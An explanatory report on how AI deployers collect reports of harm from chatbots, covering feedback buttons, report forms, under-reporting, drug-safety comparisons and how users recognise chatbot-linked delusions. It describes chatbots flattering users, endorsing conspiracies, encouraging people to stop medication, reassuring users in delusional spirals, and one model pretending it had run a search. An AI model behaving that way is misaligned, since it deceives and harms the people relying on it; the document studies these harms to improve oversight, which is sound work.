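# Designing user-facing channels for reporting harms caused by AI products

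## What a harm-reporting channel is and what it has to catch

A harm report is a statement to a company or an authority that an AI product has or may have hurt someone. The company is usually the deployer, the firm that offers the product to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying model. A reporting channel is the whole process for handling such a report: the entry point (such as a report button), the form, the sorting by severity and urgency (triage), the analysis, the reply to the reporter and the correction of the product.

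Deployers need reporting channels because they can see conversations but rarely see what happens afterwards. A chatbot company may have the transcript in which a man asks about his medication but not know that he later stopped taking it. He could report this himself, and so could his wife or doctor if they know. Someone who reports harm to another person is called a proxy reporter. People harmed by a product they never used are called affected non-users. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image has no account or transcript to refer to, and she may not know which product made the image.

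Most channels depend on spontaneous reporting, in which the deployer collects only what people choose to send. The alternative is active follow-up, in which the deployer contacts users at set times and asks what has happened to them. Under-reporting is the share of harms that never reach the channel.

### Ratings, complaints and removal requests

Deployers already receive a lot of feedback, but most of it serves purposes other than harm reporting.

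The most common kind is the rating, given with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's answers. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. When the others offered a list of reasons, it always covered quality, such as relevance or accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers also watched 13 eBay users work through imagined problems with a prototype. Some who considered their problem serious skipped the thumbs buttons, particularly if they saw them as a vote, and looked for a report option or customer support. Thirteen people testing shopping features are weak evidence of how a distressed chatbot user would behave, but it is natural to see the buttons as a vote.

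A deeper problem with ratings is that they measure whether an answer pleased the user, and a harmful answer can please. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users excessively. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the updated model encouraged some people to stop taking their medications and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints on social media had exposed the problem. According to Frik and colleagues, the company later said that one cause was a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

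A customer-service complaint asks for a remedy for one customer, such as a refund or a restored account, and the company can close it once that customer is satisfied. A harm report can also help reveal a pattern across many reports. Dai and colleagues contrast two US systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to answer it. Analysts at the vaccine reporting system VAERS instead look for adverse events that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, and no single report is conclusive.

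Removal requests concern a specific piece of content. Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can notify hosting services of illegal material, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs them to a form, which may lead to the material being removed or restricted. This process partly serves the woman in the fabricated image, who wants the picture gone. But the deployer also needs to learn that its product makes such pictures, and a team that files her message under "removal" may never pass that on. The man who stopped his medication has no content to ask the deployer to remove.

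### The routes open to a chatbot user today

Someone harmed by a large chatbot has roughly five ways to report it, and the nearest is the rating button. In ChatGPT, the user taps thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's current instructions. Gemini users can click "Bad response" and pick "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason, but they must sign in first, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. An older Anthropic help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, also told users to report harmful content from its chatbot, Claude, with the thumbs-down button. The current page, *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, gives an email address for safety issues and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, which is reasonable to ask of someone reporting a software bug but a lot to ask of someone describing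 a bad month.

In-product report menus are separate from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and many of them cover material that other people have published. ChatGPT has them for shared conversations, for GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot that users build) and for advertisements. People can report a shared conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, so this is one of the few channels open to affected people who don't use the product. Gemini has a general "Report a problem" option in its help panel and a "Report legal issue" option under each response. Some products outside the chatbot market also have report menus. Players of the video game Fortnite can report what an AI-driven character tells them under the heading "Conversational AI", according to Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character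 says in Fortnite?*.

Companies also take reports through web forms. OpenAI's *Report Content* invites reports of "potential policy violations or illegal content". It asks for links and, if the person reporting thinks the content is illegal, the specific law if possible. Mistral's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* also accepts reports of content that the user simply considers harmful. OpenAI tells people who file reports to expect an acknowledgement. However, CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that when the campaign group filed 20 reports from a simulated teenager's account in September 2025, it had received only one reply after two weeks.

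Customer support is the fallback, and OpenAI says there that it welcomes good-faith reports of harmful content.

The last route leads outside the company. Americans have sent complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Gizmodo obtained complaints, some of them about mental illness, through a freedom-of-information request and reported on them in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. The Colorado Attorney General (2025) invites complaints from residents who believe that a social chatbot company is breaking the law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency office. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public's route is for incidents of catastrophic risk, so one person's breakdown would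 not ordinarily qualify.

Most of the companies' own reporting channels start from a single response, conversation or link, so a user whose harm developed over two months of daily use has to pick one of these to report.

### Harms that are rare, stigmatised or delayed

This sort of channel can still catch faults that are common, obvious and easy to talk about, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI heard about without any formal system. Three kinds of harm are much harder to catch.

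Testers are unlikely to encounter a rare harm, even if it affects many people in total. OpenAI estimates that about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of mania or psychosis (Michigan Public, 2026). With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 people. This total includes people who would be ill even if they had never used ChatGPT. A reporting channel would help find out how many of them the product has made worse.

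A stigmatised harm is one that a person cannot report without revealing something they would rather hide. Harms from AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are an example because users must explain the relationship to report them. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users described reporting harmful experiences to the platforms and being deflected, blamed or ignored. One had encountered harmful behaviour on several platforms and said they were dismissed equally in support channels, community forums and direct contact with developers. The accounts are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that people who speak up risk being blamed or dismissed.

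A delayed harm appears long after use begins, or builds up so gradually that no single conversation looks alarming. Around the time of the GPT-4o update in late April, people on Reddit were describing "spiritual delusions" that they or others had developed with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues point out that many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. OpenAI also could not resolve them by restoring the previous model. A single case can belong to all three kinds, as a psychotic episode after months of private conversation probably does.

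### Why testing before release misses rare harms

It would be better to find such harms before anyone met them, and for rare ones simple arithmetic stands in the way. Suppose that n people try a product before release and none of them comes to harm. Let p be the true probability that any one user does. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

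(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A trial in which 3,000 people use a chatbot without harm is consistent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 people harmed among 10 million users. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the deployer would need 300,000 testers with no cases of harm.

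AI developers can generate conversations far more cheaply than they can recruit people, which helps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes past conversations with identifying details removed, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and grades the results. For new kinds of misbehaviour they set a detectable rate of about 0.003%, which is also what the rule of three gives for a clean sample of 100,000. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.)

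Estimates can also be wrong for reasons other than sample size. The same team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one known misbehaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but later measured 35.2. They blame most of that error on differences between the simulated and real settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 study of rare harmful outputs, found that rewriting a query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so finding no harm with one phrasing is weak evidence that another is safe.

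Extrapolating from small tests is a partial solution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take the queries in a small test that are most likely to trigger a bad behaviour and use them to forecast what will emerge across up to a thousand times as many queries. But all these methods count only what models write. Whether an answer hurts anyone also depends on who reads it and what that person does next, which the test data don't include. Williams and colleagues also regenerate only one reply per conversation, so their method is poorly suited to detecting delusions that take weeks to form.

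### Three older systems for comparison

Drug regulators faced this problem first, because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. They therefore practise pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, and today both patients and health professionals can file reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built FAERS for drugs and runs VAERS for vaccines jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, and it has begun to combine them in a single platform called AEMS. Analysts search the reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a product may be causing harm and justifies investigation. For instance, doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination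 in individual cases, and later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

Product safety reporting covers manufactured goods, and its distinctive feature is that reports can lead to a recall. At SaferProducts.gov, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission opened in 2011, anyone can report an injury or a hazard. The commission forwards each report to the manufacturer and publishes most of those that meet its requirements. Drivers can send complaints about vehicle defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose investigators look for a common fault across cars of the same model. According to the State of Connecticut, attorneys general from many US states have sent a letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, asking for safeguards that include recall procedures.

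Online platforms such as YouTube and TikTok are the third comparison, and the closest in appearance. Their users flag a post, choose a category and wait for a moderator to keep it or take it down. The AI companies' web forms look much like these tools, which may be why the forms focus on links, violations and removal. Platforms have long handled huge volumes of reports, and some of their experience is discouraging. *Rights without reach* (2025), a test by the German organisation HateAid of how platforms apply the Digital Services Act, found obstacles to reaching the reporting channels on every platform it examined.

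### Where reports are lost

In all of these systems a harm has to pass several points before it becomes a report, and some people drop out at each one. As a formula:

reports = people harmed × share who notice × share who blame the product × share who know where to report × share who decide to × share who finish

Each share is a fraction of the people who got through the previous step. The invented example below assumes that a chatbot harms 100 of its 10 million users.

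| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | | 100 |
| Notice the harm | 0.5 | 50 |
| Blame the product | 0.5 | 25 |
| Know where to report | 0.4 | 10 |
| Decide to report | 0.3 | 3 |
| Finish the report | 0.7 | 2.1 |

If 100 people are harmed and the deployer hears from about two of them, under-reporting is 98%. The loss can be this large even when no single step toward reporting has an absurdly low completion rate, because the rates multiply. Most adverse reactions in medicine also go unreported.

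Because the shares multiply, the early ones limit how many reports the channel can receive. Even if the deployer in the example built a form that everyone could find, wanted to use and completed, it would receive only 25 reports, because the other 75 people either never noticed the harm or never connected it with the chatbot. Proxy reporters can raise that limit, since a parent or a doctor may notice the harm, or its connection to the chatbot, when the user does not.

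Delay mostly lowers the shares of people who notice the harm and who blame the product for it, while shame lowers the share who decide to report it. If shame cut that last share from 0.3 to 0.03, the deployer could expect one report for about every 480 people harmed. With numbers this small, chance alone could also leave the deployer with no reports. The probability of that is about one in eight even if the shares are exactly as in the table and each person acts independently.

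The deployer also can't confidently use the number of reports to estimate how many people were harmed. It should expect two reports if 100 people were harmed and these shares hold, but also if 1,000 people were harmed and each was a tenth as likely to report.

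## How people come to see that an AI product harmed them

In the invented example, 75 of the 100 harmed people drop out at the first two steps, noticing the harm and blaming the product. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes the same two losses in examining how injuries turn into legal disputes and why so few of them do.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

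"The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes" divides the process of recognizing an injury and seeking a remedy into three steps. Naming is recognizing that an experience has harmed you. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they came to see their breathlessness as a problem. Blaming is deciding that someone is at fault for the injury and that something might be done about it, as when a sick worker holds his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible. Claiming is telling that party and asking for a remedy.

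Suppose the man who asked a chatbot about his medication stops taking it and falls ill two months later. To name the harm, he has to see the illness as more than a period of poor health. To blame the chatbot, he has to remember the conversation and think it affected his decision, even though the decision was his own and the chatbot may only have agreed with him. He could just as easily blame his doctor. To make a claim, he has to tell the deployer, not just his wife. Felstiner and colleagues observed that people voice some grievances to those close to them but never to the party they hold responsible.

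To report a harm, a person only has to state that the product may have hurt someone, which is less than a claim requires. A channel can therefore accept reports from people who have identified a harm but are still unsure what caused it. OpenAI's web form for reporting content includes questions about policy violations and illegality, so it suits people who are already sure of the cause.

People can also see a different harm from the one an outsider would see. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year of isolation and stress. Then an update made the companion colder, and the user felt rejected, manipulated and bereaved. The user saw the harm as the loss of the companion, while a clinician might have seen it in the earlier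 dependence. If the user had filed a report, it would probably have been about the update.

Felstiner and colleagues thought that most injuries never get past these early steps. They concluded that small claims courts and free legal services help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it, so if education and social position affect who gets that far, making these services easier to use can widen the gap between social groups. A better report form may also help users who aren't typical. A note in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* cites research in which better-off consumers were more dissatisfied with their purchases, perhaps because they expected more.

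Many chatbot users have a further difficulty because they check their beliefs with the product that is distorting them. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the rule behind number sequences. Those who received random examples that fitted the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who worked with a GPT model on its default settings.

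The paper's explanation is statistical. Unbiased examples come from the true process, but a sycophantic chatbot, one that tells users what they want to hear, draws its examples as if the user's current hypothesis were true. Each example then fits the hypothesis whether or not it is true. A user who treats the examples as independent evidence will grow more confident with each one, even while reasoning correctly.

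### Ratings of conversations that could mislead the user

Deployers might hope to detect harm without anyone having to recognise it. If harmful conversations felt worse than others, users would give them more thumbs-down ratings, even when they couldn't explain why. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had the data to check this because two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and could analyse real use of Claude.

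The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, moral judgements, or actions that ought to express the user's own values. In a severe case of distorted belief, a chatbot agrees with a user who thinks the government is plotting against them. In a severe case of distorted action, a user lets the chatbot make decisions in many parts of their life, for example by sending a partner whatever message it drafts. The researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the user went on to do.

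The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. To protect privacy, the team worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. They also compared the models' work with human labels. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

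Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two types were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development.

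Fewer conversations showed signs that the distortion had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the sample, and to have taken a distorted action, such as sending a message and regretting it, in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

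The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

When harm had already happened, ratings were still above the baseline for users who had adopted a false belief, but far below it for those who had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. The difference probably reflects whether users had noticed the harm. Most users with false beliefs kept them, and some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. Users who had sent AI-drafted messages often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". This comparison is partly circular, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one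 sign that users had acted against their values. It still suggests that ratings are more closely related to users' awareness of harm than to the harm itself.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding some other part of it. The users who gave ratings chose to do so, and all of them were using Claude. The classifiers made mistakes, and the summaries sometimes didn't match the transcripts. The researchers also couldn't know how the same user would have rated a less distorting answer.

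In an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version left people 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They nonetheless rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Less willingness to repair a relationship is a mild harm, and the researchers measured it straight after the chat, but random assignment rules out differences between the two groups of users as the explanation for the higher ratings.

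User ratings can also fail to reflect a very large drop in reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how accurate its answers stayed when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. Accuracy was 81.9% for the version told to be objective, 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings did not differ significantly between the version with no special instructions and the most sycophantic one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Participants also weren't asking the test questions, so few would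 have encountered the errors directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company used ratings like these in training. In the final stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

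Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no problems, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and had not asked its testers to look for it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

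The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Public complaints helped bring this about, though it is hard to say how much. Dai and colleagues give them most of the credit. OpenAI attributes the discovery to two days of monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up. The fault was unusually easy to report because it seemed to affect everybody and people could post screenshots that were funny or alarming enough to spread. Dai and colleagues point out that a failure would not get the same attention if it affected a small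 group and didn't make for a popular post.

In that first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with answers that please users at first and disappoint them later. It helps less with a user who still believes after six months that the chatbot is conscious, because that user may be among OpenAI's most satisfied long-term users.

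### Why satisfaction cannot stand in for harm

A simple model shows when ratings will point the wrong way. Let b be the share of all rated conversations that get a thumbs-down. Among harmed users, let r be the share who have noticed the harm by the time they rate. Let a be the thumbs-down share among those who have noticed and u the share among those who haven't. The thumbs-down share for harmed users as a whole is then

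r × a + (1 − r) × u,

and it exceeds the baseline b only if

r > (b − u) / (a − u).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give bad ratings to 20% of all conversations, 80% of those where they have noticed a harm, and 10% of those where they were harmed but haven't noticed, since people who haven't noticed tend to be pleased. The threshold is then (20 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 14%. If a smaller share of harmed users have noticed by the time they rate, harmful conversations will get fewer bad ratings than average, and training on the ratings will encourage the behaviour that causes the harm.

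Rare harms would be hard to find in average ratings even if every user noticed them immediately. If every conversation counted in the severe rate of 0.076% got a thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-down share would rise from 20% to about 20.06%, which nobody watching a chart would see. A deployer would have to know which conversations to look at, and would then have little need for the ratings.

The buttons also record only one person's view at one moment. A user who rates an answer about medication can't yet know how it will affect him over the following weeks. His wife, who sees his health deteriorate, has no button to press, and neither does a woman whose face appears in a fabricated image. Users can also give a thumbs-down to an honest answer they didn't want to hear, as the objective version in Naveed and Fain's study suggests, so a deployer that treated low ratings as reports of harm would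 also collect many false alarms.

Conversations with a thumbs-down rating are still worth reading when the user has written that they regret following the advice. Sharma and colleagues found such conversations among the low-rated ones.

### How people recognised a delusion afterwards

Most of the evidence on how people recognize that an AI product harmed them concerns chatbot-related delusions, often called spirals. It comes from small groups of people who have recovered at least enough to talk about them.

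In several of these accounts, the belief collapsed when something outside the conversation contradicted it. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT told Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, that she would meet her soulmate. She went to a beach at sunset and nobody came, but she still believed it. About a month later she went to a bookstore that the chatbot had recommended for a second attempt, and when nobody came there either, her spiral ended.

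Other people realised they had been harmed when they came across a news story about someone else. Chad Nicholls spent six months trying to build a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT, which had convinced him that he had discovered a new way to train AI. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. Then he saw a television segment about Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had been through a similar spiral. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a man identified as James, who was trying to free a supposedly sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read a newspaper article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he recognised his own case. His friends knew that he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone.

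Warnings from other people seem to work less well while a delusion lasts. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of an online community for people with such experiences. Some had dismissed the concerns of relatives and others around them. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a patient who recovered from a drug-induced psychosis wrote that he had believed he was thinking more clearly than ever and had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested he speak to a doctor.

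People can also recognize harm slowly, without any single event prompting them. Teenagers who wrote on Reddit about giving up Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, only gradually came to see their use as harmful, according to *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025). In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, they had named the harm, and some had blamed the app, but many turned to other Reddit users for advice on how to quit.

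The largest collection of cases suggests that other people often see a delusion before the user does. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through a web form. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer tell something was wrong, appeared in about 22% of the first-hand accounts and 60% of the second-hand ones. People may be unable to report this symptom while they have it, and Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may be writing about more severe cases. Only 8 of the 185 accounts mentioned recovery, and 30 described ongoing symptoms.

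Every account in the collection comes from somebody who recognised a harm and looked for a place to report it, so the collection can't show how many people never do. The interviews and news stories have the same limitation.

People who recognise a harm don't always blame the product. Yang and colleagues quote remarks from their interviews such as "Stupid" and "I was just wrong", which sound like self-blame. These people may be too hard on themselves, since *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues from a formal model that even a perfectly rational user could be drawn into a delusional spiral. Meeting others with similar experiences can shift the blame to the product. Small, now a moderator in the Human Line Project's support group, believes that her spiral and many others began with a change to ChatGPT's memory in April 2025. She may be wrong,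 but the deployer could check, because it knows when each account received the new memory.

### Designs that help people recognise harm

James and Nicholls recognised themselves in someone else's story, so a deployer could publish such stories, or at least plain descriptions of the harms it knows about. A useful description would present the harm as the person experiences it: "Some people who talked to the chatbot for hours every day came to believe that it was conscious, or that they had made a great discovery with it. Some stopped sleeping or withdrew from their families." A phrase such as "risk of emotional over-reliance" would have meant little to either man. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to list known limitations even when it announces small updates, and those lists would be a natural place to start.

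Descriptions should also be public, so that relatives, doctors and journalists can find them and pass them on. James, for example, was hiding his project from OpenAI because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down, so a warning from OpenAI inside ChatGPT might have confirmed his fears.

The other approach is to ask about the person's life instead of the product. A person in a spiral will misjudge the product if asked "Was this answer helpful?", but can more easily give truthful answers about their own life. In its form for relatives, the Human Line Project asks how the person's behaviour or emotions changed after they began using the chatbot and whether they withdrew from real-world relationships. The form also lists concrete consequences, such as hospitalisation, divorce and job loss. A deployer could ask users themselves similar questions, such as how they have been sleeping,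 whether they see friends less, and whether they have spent money on something the chatbot suggested. Someone who is certain that the chatbot is conscious can still report sleeping four hours a night. Users don't have to blame the product for these changes, because analysts can look for a link with it across many answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with users periodically, as friends do. It would be safer to put the questions outside the conversation, given how readily ChatGPT reassured Nicholls. (Repeating them over months is a form of active follow-up, which matters most for harms that build up slowly.)

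The main objection is that such prompts may suggest harms that never occurred. Felstiner and colleagues raised this concern about their own field. They wrote that asking workers about the symptoms of asbestosis is likely to influence both what the workers perceive and the illness itself, and they expected the problem to be worse for purely psychological injuries. They also quoted research on accident victims, whose feelings about what had happened often came largely from suggestions by lawyers, police and friends. Someone who reads that chatbots can cause delusions may start to see an ordinary enthusiasm, or a depression with other causes, as harm from a chatbot.

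When a harm is rare, publishing a description of it could convince more people wrongly than rightly that they were harmed, even if it misleads only a tiny share of users. In the invented example of 10 million users, 25 of the 100 harmed people notice the harm and blame the chatbot. Suppose a published description doubles this to 50 but also persuades 1 in 100,000 unharmed users that the chatbot has hurt them. The description then leads 25 more people to blame the chatbot correctly and about 100 to blame it wrongly.

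Careful questioning can reduce this problem. An open question should come before any list of harms, and questions should allow for changes for better as well as for worse. Dated events are especially useful, because a question asked in June can't have caused a hospital admission in March, although it can change what the patient thinks caused it. The deployer can also measure the effect of the description by showing it to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' reports. If the extra reports describe lost jobs and hospital stays that began before anyone saw the description, it is probably helping people recognise real harms. If they mostly describe vague unease that began afterwards, the description is probably causing some of what it was meant to find, and the deployer should rewrite it.

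## Why people who know they were harmed do not report

In the invented example, 25 of the 100 people harmed realize the chatbot harmed them, and about two of those tell the deployer. The other 23 don't know where to report, decide against it or give up partway through. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked doctors, patients and shoppers why they don't report problems. They have studied chatbot users much less, so most of the evidence a deployer can use comes from those other groups.

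### What doctors leave out

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). They gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse drug reactions in hospitals or general practice. In the median study, 94% of those reactions had never reached the official reporting system.

This figure mostly describes health professionals, who for a long time were the only people allowed to report in many countries. It probably includes reactions that doctors failed to recognise as well as ones they recognised but didn't report. Under-reporting also varied widely, from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, which means the share of reactions reported ranged from 2% to 18%, a ninefold difference.

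Serious reactions are reported only somewhat more often. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median under-reporting rate was 85%.

An extreme case is toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction, usually to a medicine, in which the skin comes away in sheets. Patients often end up in burn centres, so it is hard to overlook. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that Canada's national programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. The 14 burn centres that supplied figures had admitted 250 patients with it, so by their count nine in ten cases went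 unreported. From hospital discharge records, the researchers estimated 674 cases nationally, which would mean only about 4% were reported. That estimate is rough because the discharge code also covered milder skin conditions, and the researchers had to estimate what share of the patients had this one.

Some hospitals do much better. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes an Australian hospital where staff had filed reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In another Australian study, staff at several hospitals used their own hospital's system to report 44% of 222 severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs. Reporting to a colleague in the same hospital may be easier than reporting to a national agency, although these hospitals may also have been unusually careful.

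### Inman's "seven deadly sins"

In 1976 W. H. W. Inman, a pioneer of pharmacovigilance, proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". He revised it twice and other researchers have added to it, so versions differ. A common one runs as follows:

- ignorance of what to report, or how
- complacency, the belief that only safe drugs reach the market
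- diffidence, the fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion
- lethargy, which covers procrastination and lack of time or interest
- fear of a lawsuit or an investigation
- guilt at having harmed a patient
- ambition to keep interesting cases for one's own publications.

Later versions separately list indifference (the belief that one case can't add to medical knowledge) and insecurity (the belief that nobody can really tell whether the drug was the cause).

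*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. Ignorance appeared in 86% of them, lethargy in 85%, complacency in 46% and diffidence in 45%. Ambition appeared in only two studies. The team found that little had changed since its similar review in 2009.

These are percentages of studies, and they depend heavily on what the researchers chose to ask. Lack of feedback appeared in only 6 of the 65 studies and complacency in 30, but where each appeared, an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason. A deployer that wants to know why its users don't report harms should therefore ask an open question before listing likely reasons.

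Doctors also hold back reports that they think would add nothing. In one survey cited by Aung and colleagues, physicians' reasons for not reporting a reaction included that it was already well known (76%), that it was too trivial (71%), and that its cause was uncertain (66%). They were most likely to report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug. Reporting selectively like this is sensible for discovering new harms but makes it hard to track known ones. If reports of a fault fall after a deployer announces a fix, the fix may have worked, or people may have stopped reporting the fault because they thought the company already knew.

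### What patients say

Patients in many countries can now report adverse drug reactions directly, but few researchers have asked them why they don't. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found 13 suitable studies published since 2006. Ignorance was the most common reason, given by between 11% and 73% of patients in 10 of the studies. Complacency and lethargy appeared in six studies each. Between 15% and 36% of patients in those studies gave complacency as a reason, and between 4% and 17% gave lethargy.

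The range for ignorance is so wide partly because the category is broad. It includes people who didn't recognise the reaction, people who didn't know that patients could report one, and people who didn't know what a report required. A clearer form would help only the last group.

The studies are also weak. Costa and colleagues rated six of the 13 as high quality, and none described the people who had declined to take part. The largest had 4,981 respondents but a response rate of 6%. People who ignore surveys probably ignore report forms too, so the research may be missing the patients who are least likely to report.

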